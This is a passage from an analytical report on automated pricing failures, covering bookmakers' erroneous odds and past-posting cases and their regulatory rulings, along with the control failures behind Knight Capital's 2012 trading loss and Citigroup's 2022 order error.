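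The complainants' side had a stronger argument based on earlier bets. One of them had placed similar bets at similar odds between 29 March and 13 April, and bet365 had settled both the winning and losing bets without objection. If the error was obvious, it is fair to ask why a professional bookmaker missed it for 20 days. Probably nobody at bet365 had looked at the price. That supports the finding that a person who did look would have seen the error, but it also suggests poor monitoring.

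Earlier decisions give some idea of how large an error has to be.

| Case | Odds offered | Intended or revised odds | Times too high | When the bookmaker acted | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sportsbet, May 2019 | 1.29 to 2.25 | 1.10 to 1.50 | 1.2 to 1.5 | Before the first match | Had to pay in full |
| MoneyBall, November 2021 | 2.75 to 13.00 | 1.40 to 2.40 | 2.0 to 5.4 | About five hours before the races | Could cancel |
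| bet365, April 2025 | 26.00 and 34.00 | 3.00 | 8.7 to 11.3 | After paying the winners | Could reprice |
| Sportsbet, April 2018 | 501 | About 2.30 | 218 | Ten minutes into the match | Could cancel |

MoneyBall's supplier had sent it the previous day's prices for a harness racing meeting, according to the Northern Territory Racing Commission. The 2018 Sportsbet error lasted only four minutes. The Commission decided that case five days after ruling against Sportsbet in the other.

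The case that Sportsbet lost was about bets on whether any player would reach 40 disposals in an Australian football match. Its error was as large as bet365's when measured by the multi that combined all nine matches, which 86% of customers in the affected markets placed. The highest wrong odds for that multi were 123.04, or 11.8 times the corrected odds of 10.40. But the Commission looked only at the odds for each match. Sportsbet had already paid its customers A$675,000, calculated at the corrected odds, and now owed them the rest.

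The Commission's bet365 decision lists the 40-disposal case among those in which bookmakers could rely on an error, then apparently cites the same case as the exception. This is probably a slip, because the ruling in that case is clear.

The Commission's use of betting histories is harder to defend, because an objective test should ignore a customer's history whichever side it favours. In the 2018 case, the Commission noted that the customer had often bet on the same type of market and must have known the usual prices. In the bet365 case, three weeks of similar prices did not help the customer, because the test was objective.

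The result also depends on the contract, which the bookmaker writes and the regulator approves. By September 2023 Sportsbet's terms no longer required an error to be obvious, only "material", for example because the odds were much higher than in the past. The terms also covered the combined price of a multi. The customers who won in 2019 might well have lost under these terms. The Commission applied them in May 2026, when it let Sportsbet cancel bets that would have paid A$234,335.79 at the offered odds and A$658.90 at the correct ones.

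Under the current law, customers can have a tribunal review a decision only if the stake exceeded A$500 or the payout exceeded A$20,000. Only the A$1,000 bet qualified.

### Who should get the losing stakes

After the Commission issued its preliminary findings, one complainant argued that if a system error had produced the odds, it had also affected losing bets, so bet365 should refund those stakes. The Commission rejected this because bet365's terms provide for repricing winning bets but not for refunding losing ones, and because a losing bet pays nothing at any odds.

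The table compares the possible remedies for every A$100 staked at 34.00, if a third of the money is on winning bets.

| Remedy | Paid to winners | Paid to losers | Bookmaker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at 34.00 | A$1,133 | A$0 | −A$1,033 |
| Reprice winners at 3.00 | A$100 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Cancel every bet | A$33 | A$67 | A$0 |
| Reprice winners and refund losers | A$100 | A$67 | −A$67 |

Refunding the losers while paying the winners at 3.00 would give customers a bet they could not lose, so the Commission was right to refuse that as compensation. But the complainant's point is a good argument against repricing in general. Customers who lost had risked their money for a chance at 34 times their stake, which bet365 would not have paid if it had found the error in time. Some of them would never have bet at 3.00. Cancelling every bet returns customers' stakes and costs the bookmaker no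 more than repricing. BetEasy and DraftKings both refunded losing bets.

### How repricing weakens the reason to look early

Suppose customers stake A$200 a day on a combination at 34.00. If the bookmaker has to pay those odds, each day of delay in finding the error costs it about A$2,070 on average. If it can reprice the winning bets afterwards, the delay costs it nothing, and it profits from the extra bets if the revised odds include a margin. It still has to find the error, because it pays the full odds on any winning bet it misses. But it can wait for the results and examine only the large winning bets, which takes less work than checking prices beforehand.

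bet365 did bear some of the cost. It let customers keep their winnings from bets settled before 17 April, as a gesture of goodwill, so its late discovery was not free. It also meant that a customer who won on 13 April could keep the full payout while one who won on 17 April could not. The Commission praised the gesture but did not require it. New Jersey, by contrast, made bet365 repay customers for similar changes, which Vixio dates to between December 2020 and November 2022.

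The Commission had earlier said that error rules should not excuse a lack of vigilance, and that principle would have applied here. But when it restated the limits of those rules in the MoneyBall decision of July 2023, it mentioned only errors of judgement and missed market movements. In the bet365 case, it did not consider whether 20 days was too long for the fault to go unnoticed.

Early discovery matters to customers because it gives them time to bet again, as Sportsbet's customers could in September 2023. In April 2022, however, the Commission records that Sportsbet found an error about 15 hours before the first match and cancelled one customer's bets 14 hours later, but did not notify him until roughly an hour after the match had begun.

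A rule could reward bookmakers for finding errors early by letting them cancel or reprice bets freely until the event starts and charging them for errors they find later. The charge could equal the cost of the complainant's proposal to refund the losers as well as reprice the winners. That would be A$67 for every A$100 staked, far less than paying at 34.00, and the total would grow with each day of delay. Paying it to customers would encourage some to hunt for faults, since they could not lose by betting on one. The regulator could instead collect the same amount as a fine and require the bookmaker to cancel every affected bet.

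## FanDuel in 2018 and the Bellagio in 2020, bets taken after play had moved on

During live betting, wrong or late match data can leave an engine accepting bets at odds that no longer fit the match. In September 2018, FanDuel offered odds of 750–1 for 18 seconds on an American football team that was about to attempt an easy winning kick. In June 2020, kiosks at the Bellagio casino in Las Vegas took pre-match bets for about an hour and a half on baseball games that had already begun.

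### Eighteen seconds at 750–1

On 16 September 2018, the Denver Broncos trailed the Oakland Raiders by two points with just over a minute left. Denver had the ball, and FanDuel offered decimal odds of 4.40 on a Denver win. A 26-yard pass then brought Denver close enough to try a 36-yard field goal, worth three points. According to News 12 New Jersey's *Full statement from FanDuel regarding Broncos vs. Raiders glitch*, the odds should have shortened to 1.17, but the company's pricing system posted 751.00. Kickers in the league had made 86% of their attempts from 30 to 39 yards the previous season (WCBU, 2018). At that rate, a $1 bet on Denver at 751.00 would return about $640 on average.

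ESPN reports that FanDuel blamed an error in the live-odds feed. That could mean the engine received wrong data or miscalculated from correct data. One guess is that the feed recorded the pass as an interception, because the odds would have made some sense if Denver had just lost the ball.

Twelve customers bet at the wrong odds, according to Associated Press' *APNewsBreak*. One of them, Anthony Prince, bet $110 at the Meadowlands counter and received a ticket worth $82,610. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel sportsbook’s $82,000 glitch has Jersey man questioning integrity, regulators investigating* (2018) reports that another bettor had tipped him off. FanDuel reported the error to the regulator but refused to pay Prince in full. It offered him the roughly $18 he would have won at the correct odds, plus $500 and tickets to three New York Giants games, and he declined.

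FanDuel's rules let it settle bets at the correct price after an obvious error. New Jersey barred bookmakers from rescinding bets without approval but, according to Legal Sports Report, had no specific procedure for such errors. David Rebuck, who headed the state's regulator, agreed that 750–1 was clearly an error. He said the core issue was how it had happened, "given the checks and balances". FanDuel held talks with the regulator and, four days after the game, agreed to pay every winning ticket in full. It did not disclose the total, but Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Sportsbook Pays Erroneous Tickets At Full Value After NFL Betting Glitch* puts the two best-known tickets at more than $130,000. Legal Sports Report's 2020 article *What Now?* wrongly dates the error to 2019.

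Comparing each new price with the play that caused it could have exposed the error. When a trailing team gains 26 yards, keeps the ball and still has time to kick, its odds should shorten, but FanDuel's lengthened 171-fold. The engine could also have withheld any price that changed more than tenfold until a second calculation from a different data source confirmed it. A real interception might also trigger that rule, but suspending betting for a few extra seconds would do little harm.

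### Start times typed in by hand

On 28 June 2020, customers placed about 50 bets on Korean and Taiwanese baseball, nearly all of them at the Bellagio's self-service kiosks. The games began at 1 and 2 a.m., and the bets came between 1:30 and 3 a.m., according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Bets after games started sting Bellagio, report says*. The kiosks were still offering pre-match odds. In one example from Rapp (2020), *Las Vegas Bettors Investigated for Exploiting In-Progress Baseball Games*, the NC Dinos were on offer at 1.91 and broke a scoreless tie with a three-run homer at 2:28 a.m. Customers also bet on one team at underdog odds when it was leading 10–2.

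The winning bets came to nearly $250,000. More than half of that came from a single $250 bet with ten legs, which had a payout of $137,107. Its odds of 548 average about 1.88 per leg, which are ordinary odds for an even chance. The customers had still taken a risk, as some bettors argued, but this makes little difference. If knowing the score raised each leg's chance of winning to 80%, and the legs were independent, all ten would win only 11% of the time, but the bet would still return about $59 on average for each $1 staked.

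The start times were wrong because of a manual entry error. Legal Sports Report found that staff had to type them into the system behind the Bellagio's terminals. MGM, which owns the casino, had relaunched its sports betting that March in a joint venture with the European company GVC. Ed Miller, co-founder of an odds supplier, suspected that the new platform had contributed. Joe Brennan, who runs a data company, suggested that MGM work out the time zones between Korea and Nevada. The two zones would be easy to confuse, but none of these accounts gives the times that staff entered.

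The engine probably had an automatic stop, the scheduled start time. Sportradar's format, for example, lets a market include a scheduled closing time, typically the start of the event. Such a stop fails when the scheduled time is later than the actual start. Sportradar sends the match's status in a separate field, which changes when play begins. If the Bellagio's engine had closed each market at the scheduled time or the first report of play, whichever came first, it would have stopped the bets at the first pitch, but it is unclear whether MGM had live data on these games.

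The betting took place in the middle of the night, and no person stopped it in time either. BetMGM's publicity staff even tweeted a picture of the winning ten-leg ticket, according to Sports Insider. Robert Walker, a former MGM sportsbook director, told Legal Sports Report that someone should have caught the mistake after the first bet.

MGM probably lost less than $50,000, much less than the headlines suggested. Customers had already cashed some tickets, but Barnes reports in *BetMGM confirms victory in past-posting dispute* that the Nevada Gaming Control Board let BetMGM cancel and refund more than $200,000 in outstanding bets. Betting after the start, known as past posting, is an old problem. In the Associated Press' *Bellagio error may be biggest sportsbook loss for Vegas*, seven Las Vegas bookmakers could not recall a larger case, but all had taken such losses.

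A second source for start times would catch many typing errors. If the two sources disagree, the engine can close the market at the earlier time until a trader has checked, though this means losing some late bets. A similar check, comparing the entered date with the date of the match, would have caught a Kambi trader's error in 2021. The trader entered 14 May for a bet on Marcus Rashford to score in a match on 13 May. According to GGB News' *NJ Sports Fans Bet Game Already Played*, 86 customers won $15,000 on it before the companies cancelled the bets.

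Even two schedules can both be wrong if an event starts early. ABC News' *New Jersey fines sports betting firms for taking bets* describes a boxing match that the bookmaker William Hill had listed for noon. The match ran from 11:15 to 11:55, and William Hill took bets after it ended. Only live data can catch an early start. For minor events without such data, the bookmaker can close the market an hour before the scheduled start, though it will lose some business.

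### A spectator who sees the goal first

In the earlier football example, the engine offers 3.30 on the home team just before it scores, and the goal raises the team's chance of winning to 78%. Suppose a spectator at the ground sees the goal and submits a bet two seconds later. The old odds may still be available, depending on how quickly the feed reports the goal. Sportradar's *Latency Indicator* grades matches by data delay, from under 4 seconds to 16 or more, and gives an example in which the delay grows from about 5 seconds to 11 during play.

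Bookmakers' usual defence is an acceptance delay. The engine holds each live bet for a few seconds, then checks whether the odds have changed or the market has closed. Let *b* be the time the spectator needs to submit the bet, *d* the acceptance delay and *L* the lag in the feed, all in seconds. The bet gets through at the old odds if

*b* + *d* < *L*.

| Lag in the feed | Acceptance delay | Engine decides, after the goal | Result |
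|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | None | 2 seconds | Accepted at 3.30 |
| 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | Rejected |
| 11 seconds | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | Accepted at 3.30 |
| 11 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds | Rejected |
| 18 seconds | 15 seconds | 17 seconds | Accepted at 3.30 |

Sportradar sets default delays of 8 seconds for matches covered from television, 7 for coverage from the venue and 6 for data from umpires. It can add 2 or 4 seconds for customers it suspects of betting late, and a separate model can adjust the delay when a feed slows down. The maximum delay is 15 seconds, which is too short for some matches in the slowest grade. A bookmaker should keep live markets on those matches closed, or at least set very low stake limits.

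Some evidence suggests that bettors with faster information affect prices. In *Evidence of in-play insider trading on a UK betting exchange*, Brown (2011) studied second-by-second Betfair prices from the 2008 Wimbledon men's final. The gap between offers to bet for and against Rafael Nadal averaged 0.61 percentage points during the match, 0.98 during tie-breaks and 0.52 in the five minutes after them. Brown concludes that people offering bets were protecting themselves against others who saw the points sooner. The gap may also have widened because each point in a tie-break moves the odds further, so the evidence is indirect.

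Delays inconvenience everyone else. If the odds change at random moments, every 20 seconds on average, they will change during an 8-second delay for about a third of bets. An engine that rejects all of these bets turns away many customers who had no special knowledge. Accepting bets when the odds have changed only slightly avoids most of the rejections.

The betting exchange Smarkets tried a narrower delay. SBC News (2015) describes a feature that matches bets instantly but holds them for 8 seconds in "danger periods", and cancels them if a goal or red card follows. This spares customers most of the waiting, but late bets can still stand when a goal comes from an attack that nobody had marked as dangerous.

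Delays can also favour one side of a bet. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reports that Crypto.com's exchange delays customers' sports bets by three seconds but exempts market makers, the firms that quote prices there. Market makers could use those three seconds to change their prices before a customer's bet goes through.

An acceptance delay gives less protection against a price that is wrong from the start. With a 7-second delay, FanDuel would still have accepted bets submitted in the first 11 of the 18 seconds that it offered the wrong price. If the 12 customers bet at an even rate, about seven of them would have had their bets accepted.

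### Closing a market when the data stops

A stop signal also closes markets at key events, although Sportradar lets bookmakers ignore some of the reasons for stopping. When betting resumes, an extra flag can show that the stop was recent, and cautious bookmakers can stay closed until the flag disappears.

Those signals can't arrive if the connection fails, so the engine also needs a maximum age for its data. Sportradar's *Alive* describes a message that its system sends every 10 seconds to show that it is working. It recommends suspending live markets after 15 seconds without one, although Sportradar's software waits 20 by default. For matches more than five minutes from kick-off, it recommends waiting five minutes. Bookmakers can lose less business by accepting restricted bets, such as those with lower betting limits.

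Suppose the connection fails just after one of these messages, and a goal follows a second later. With a 15-second limit, the market stays open at the old odds for 14 more seconds. If the engine holds each bet for 7 seconds before accepting it, bets from the last 7 seconds are still pending when the market closes, so the spectator has only the first 7 seconds to place a bet that will be accepted. With the 20-second default, the spectator has 12 seconds. A much shorter limit would cause needless closures. At 11 seconds, for instance, a message just over a second late would close every live market that depends on it.

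The engine has to measure the age of its data from the timestamp inside each message, since old messages can keep arriving at regular intervals. When a lost connection returns, the engine should recover all the missing updates before it reopens betting, because the odds may still be out of date.

### When "stale lines" became a typing error

Bookmakers need to record how old their data is so that they can explain faults afterwards. In September 2022 a customer of Sporting Index, a British spread-betting company, bet £150 a point that the biggest winning margin in the first week of the American football season would be above 16. It was 23, so he expected to win £1,050. Sporting Index cancelled the bet and told him that he had bet on "stale lines" that should have timed out. He replied that he had placed the bet 23 hours before the first game.

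The company then called it a pricing error and later said that a trader had entered the wrong numbers while adjusting the model by hand. It could not produce records from the time, which it attributed to a transfer of business. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service recommended that the company pay the customer because it had provided no evidence of an error.

The ombudsman who made the final decision let the cancellation stand but ordered Sporting Index to pay £200 for the error and the delay in telling the customer. The company's price implied a margin of about 15, and the biggest weekly margin had been lower than that in only five of 937 weeks since 1966. This history is good evidence that the price was wrong, but it can't show whether the cause was old data, which would call for a stricter age limit, or a typing error, which would call for a check on manual changes. Sporting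 Index could have identified the cause quickly if it had stored the age of the price and any manual change with each bet.

### Which stops are too fast for people

A trader can press a button in under a second but first has to notice an alert and judge whether the price is wrong. FanDuel took bets from a new customer every 1.5 seconds on average. A trader who needed 10 seconds would have let through bets from about seven customers, while an automatic stop that took 2 seconds would have let through bets from one or two. The Gambling Commission describes some customers who are faster still because they use software that automatically finds and bets on out-of-date prices.

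People can also take far longer than 10 seconds. In January 2023 a bet365 trader failed to suspend a Premier League football market while the company waited for an official result. Legal Sports Report's *Bet365 Hit With Another NJ Sports Betting Fine* reports that the market stayed open for nine minutes, during which one customer placed two bets worth $163,000. bet365 refunded the bets, and the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement fined the company $33,000 for this and other violations.

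The table shows estimates of how much each fault could add to payouts while a trader spent 30 seconds responding to an alert, based on the known payouts at the wrong odds.

| Fault | Potential payout added per second | Added in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| FanDuel, 2018 (two tickets only) | $7,200 | $217,000 |
| DraftKings, 2023 (Massachusetts only) | $740 | $22,000 |
| Bellagio, 2020 | $46 | $1,400 |
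| BetEasy, 2019 (after staff noticed) | A$17 | A$520 |

If a bookmaker can tolerate a loss of $5,000 and its traders need 30 seconds to respond, any fault that adds more than about $170 a second to its losses needs an automatic stop. Losses at FanDuel and DraftKings grew much faster than that. A trader could have limited the losses at the Bellagio and BetEasy if an alert had reached someone with the power to close the markets.

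These averages don't show sudden jumps, such as BetEasy's single A$250 bet at 757.58, so a limit on payouts has to work automatically even when bets arrive slowly. Reopening a market is less urgent, so a trader can make that decision.

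## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, failed stops in share trading

In automated share trading, as in an odds engine, software commits a firm's money faster than people can check each decision, and a fault keeps adding to the losses until somebody stops it. Official findings on share trading contain much more detail about the controls, because financial regulators investigated them. Gambling regulators mostly had to decide whether a bookmaker owed its customers money, so they often did not record who noticed a fault or why stopping it took so long.

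On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost about $460m after its software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58m, entered an order for $444bn, and sold $1.4bn before cancelling the rest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings on Knight in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Two British regulators published findings on Citigroup, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in its *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) in its own *Final Notice* (2024). Both firms settled. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, and the FCA notes that Citigroup did not dispute its conclusions.

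### Old code on one server

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, so Knight wrote new router code, meant to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To mark orders for the new programme, Knight reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg.

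Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. On 1 August the other seven handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with $3.5bn of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15bn of shares it did not own in 74 others, and had to buy them back.

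Heavy buying pushes a share's price up, and the buyer then loses money when it sells at the normal price. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (The New York Times, 2012) suggests that Knight lost most of the money this way. The firm later raised its figure for the loss to $461.1m, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012). The loss was about 7% of the $6.65bn in unwanted positions and averaged $10m for each minute that the router ran out of control.

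Jacob List of DraftKings warned that a future error could financially cripple his company. An error in 2012 nearly destroyed Knight Capital. Rexrode (2012), in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, reports that the firm's shares lost 75% of their value in two days. A group of other financial firms then rescued it.

The SEC found that a written procedure requiring a second technician to check all eight servers could have prevented the event, although Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Bloomberg Television, "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things." The technician could have done the check in a few minutes.

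The router also needed a check on its output. For every parent order,

shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares the customer ordered.

Like the tests for same-game multis, this test does not require the correct price. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass that information to the router.

### Ninety-seven emails and a limit that stopped nothing

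Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, its systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff, reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders for pre-market trading triggered these emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening.

The emails mentioned a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, so anyone who knew the router's history might have recognised the danger. Knight would have had a better chance of catching the problem if it had made one person responsible for clearing every new error before the market opened.

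When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that Knight could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2m limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5m a second, so the account probably passed its limit within seconds. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, which kept sending orders.

The monitoring screen did not help much. It raised no alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

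Knight may have had good reason not to stop all trading over a $2m position, but an automatic stop at $200m would, at the average rate, have taken effect after about 81 seconds and held the loss to roughly $14m. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version, known as a rollback, is a normal response to a faulty update. But incoming orders still carried the reused flag, and those servers still held the Power Peg code, so they began running it too.

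If each server received an equal share of the orders, the fault affected one order in eight before the rollback and every order afterwards. The SEC does not give the time of the rollback, so how much of the loss the rollback caused is unclear.

Knight had changed both the code and the meaning of the flag, but its staff reversed only the code. Sportsbet's withdrawal of its pricing adjustment in May 2019 was similarly incomplete. Before a rollback, engineers need to check that the old version can handle the data it will now receive, which is hard to do properly while losing $10m a minute.

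Knight needed a kill switch, a control that immediately stops an automated system from sending new orders or taking new bets. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, and staff could then have looked for the fault without adding to the loss. Every five minutes of delay cost an average of about $51m. The router generally handled a little over 1% of US share trading, and Knight as a whole handled about 10%, so much of the firm's business could probably have continued without it.

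The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. Staff needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a failing system, and without them they had no shutdown procedure to rehearse.

An odds engine is easier to stop safely than Knight's trading system. Once a bookmaker closes its markets, it takes on no new liabilities, whereas Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought. The switch has to work when the engine is faulty, so it should block bets at a separate point between the engine and the customers, without requiring anyone to change the pricing software. Bookmakers can test it at a quiet hour, which would also show staff how long it takes to reopen. A trader who has closed every market in a drill has less reason to spend five hours investigating first, as BetEasy's staff did.

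### How $58m became $444bn

The Citigroup trader was working on a British public holiday. A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling European shares. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system.

That system accepted either the dollar value of a basket of shares or the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. At $7,684.40 a unit, that comes to about $446bn, close to the regulators' figure of $444bn. As with DraftKings' player totals, the system applied a sensible number to the wrong thing.

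The trader checked the order's value in a field that normally multiplies the units by the index price. But the price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58m. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

The placeholder was dangerous because it produced a believable answer, as did the zero in BetEasy's requests. An order system that has no price should show an error and stop.

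### 711 warnings in one box

At 08:56 the order system displayed a box with 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at once, so the trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens to see them all. At two seconds a line, reading them would have taken nearly 24 minutes.

According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 lines reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. The box let the trader choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling, and the trader chose to override.

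Most of the soft warnings were for individual orders that exceeded $50m or 30% of a stock's average daily trading. The most useful warning would have been the one about the basket's total value, for which the system had a soft limit of $100m. That warning was at the bottom of the list, and because the price feed was down, it showed only that the system could not find the value.

The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box, which did show the remaining total of about $196bn. The number of warnings can't fully explain the mistake, because the trader also missed a single large figure in a much shorter box. Habit may be part of the explanation, since dismissing a frequent warning is usually harmless and traders learn to do it quickly. In November 2020 another trader on the desk had dismissed a warning about price limits and later indicated that traders often received it because of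 problems with data and limits.

A better confirmation box would ask the trader to type the order's total value before the software displayed it. This trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have rejected the order because the two figures did not match. Typing the total would add a few seconds to each large order, which is a reasonable delay for a basket worth more than $100m.

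### What the hard blocks let through

The hard blocks cancelled any single order above $2bn or 200 million shares. They removed 58 of the 349 orders and more than half the basket's value.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196bn |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Not suspended during trading | 42 | $24.6bn |
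| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The orders in the basket averaged $1.3bn, so most passed under the $2bn limit. In the basket the trader intended, they would have averaged about $166,000. DraftKings' stake limits had the same weakness, since they restricted each bet but not the total liability.

The system also treated each blocked order as a separate problem. When 58 orders in a basket are too large, the others are probably wrong as well. Citigroup could have cancelled the whole basket as soon as one order hit a hard block. Similarly, an odds engine could hold back all the multis on a match when several fail a check.

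After the incident, Citigroup changed four limits within two weeks.

| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of a basket | No hard block in London; $4bn in New York | $4bn |
| Value of one order in a basket | $2bn | $250m |
| Order size compared with the stock's average daily trading | No hard block for orders sent to the algorithm | 95% |
| Price move that suspends trading in a stock | 15% | 5% |

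The FCA found that either the first or the third limit would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value since 2013. In March 2020, staff raised the limit on price moves from 5% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the incident.

Even the new $4bn limit allows a basket 69 times as large as the intended one. The limit is still useful because the algorithm spreads sales over the day in line with normal trading volumes, so a smaller basket sells more slowly. If sales were in proportion to the basket's size, the algorithm would have sold about $29m of a $3.9bn basket in the same time, instead of the $1.4bn it did sell.

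This gradual selling was also one of the main reasons the loss was not far worse. In just under 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189bn it had accepted. Bookmakers could similarly gain time by limiting how quickly the total liability on a match can grow.

### Monitors who missed the alerts

Eight minutes before the warnings appeared, the team that normally monitored these orders had handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders, because of planned leave. Within six seconds of the start of trading, the new desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25m. The monitoring software showed that they all came from one trader, but the desk did not escalate them. When share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause.

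A second monitoring team saw little of the problem because its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, about 34 minutes after the selling began and 20 minutes after it had stopped. When nobody replied, the team waited four hours before following up.

The trader had received too many warnings to read, and the second team could not see the scale of the error from the few it had received. Both needed one message that grouped the orders, such as "284 orders from one trader, $189bn in total". Citigroup had already had part of this problem in May 2018, when staff missed an important alert in a list that was not ranked by value, and the firm lost $2.7m.

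At 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade, the trader happened to see a large negative position where there should have been a positive one. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and the selling stopped at 09:10:30. At the average rate, Citigroup sold about $350m of shares in those three and a half minutes. The trader knew what was wrong and had the authority to stop it, so a cancel command that worked the first time would have prevented many of those sales.

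Citigroup had another incident in May 2021. Staff had asked for the removal of some checks that duplicated earlier ones, and a bug also disabled the control that detected duplicate orders. The router then sent about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Citigroup's monitors noticed nothing because the disabled control produced no alerts. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45, after the router had generated 1,066,493 of them. That many orders would take about half an hour at 600 a second, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

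Firms can detect this kind of failure by sending a bad test order and confirming that the control blocks it. A bookmaker could likewise submit an impossible multi to its own engine every few minutes. If the engine quotes odds on it, or if no alert reaches the monitoring desk, something is broken.

### Which share trades could be cancelled

On the day of Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange reviewed unusual trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six of them. HPPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) quotes the exchange's test. The exchange cancelled trades in those six stocks between 9:30 and 10:15 if their price was at least 30% above or below the stock's opening price that day.

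Wizzard Software, one of the six, had closed at $3.50 the night before, then rose above $14. If it opened at $3.50, the exchange cancelled trades at $4.55 or more and at $2.45 or less. Trades in Harley-Davidson stood, although its shares suddenly fell 12%. Knight therefore had to bear nearly all of its loss.

Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman at the time, defended this result, saying in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes. After a sudden market fall in May 2010, when firms filed numerous requests to undo trades, exchanges had adopted clearer rules on cancelling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Schapiro did not want to go beyond those rules for Knight.

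Citigroup's trades stood as well. Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, reports that the main Swedish share index fell 7.9%, but Nasdaq Stockholm reviewed the trades and saw no reason to cancel them. A market participant had caused the fall, and the exchange's own systems had worked normally. Citigroup lost $48m.

| | Share trades on 1 August 2012 | Bets at wrong odds |
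|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The exchange | Usually the bookmaker; in some places, the regulator |
| Test | A fixed percentage from the opening price | Often whether the error was obvious or material under the bookmaker's terms |
| Time to a ruling | Same day | About 26 months for BetEasy and 16 for bet365 |

Under a 30% test like the exchange's, BetEasy, DraftKings and bet365 could still have cancelled most of the affected bets, because their errors were all much larger than that. A bookmaker offering odds 30% above the fair price loses an average of 30 cents for every dollar staked. Sportsbet's 2019 error produced odds 18% to 50% above the original ones, so it could have cancelled some of the bets but not others.

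There is also a good reason to protect share traders more than bettors. A person who sold Harley-Davidson shares that morning could not tell that Knight was the buyer or that its orders were a mistake, whereas BetEasy's customers could see the mistake in the odds. The seller may also have used the money to buy something else straight away.

Gambling regulators could still adopt a fixed threshold and have someone other than the bookmaker apply it. The reference price could be the average price at bookmakers that use other suppliers. For multis whose legs make each other more likely, it could instead be the product of the legs' odds. Customers would then know the rule before they bet, and regulators would less often have to decide what a reasonable person would have noticed.

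### Bearing the loss was not enough

The earlier betting cases suggested that bookmakers have less reason to prevent errors if they can cancel the resulting bets. Knight complicates that argument, because it had to bear nearly all of its losses and still had poor controls. It had already lost nearly $7.5m in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

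Citigroup also had earlier warnings from its auditors, who reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders were right to override soft warnings, and that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. Evidently, neither firm saw the risk of a rare loss as reason enough to fix its controls in time.

Regulators can also fine a firm for missing controls, on top of its trading loss. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12m in the first case under its market access rule, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Citigroup paid £27.8m to the FCA and £33.9m to the PRA, together well above its trading loss. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined Citigroup's European unit another €12.975m (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

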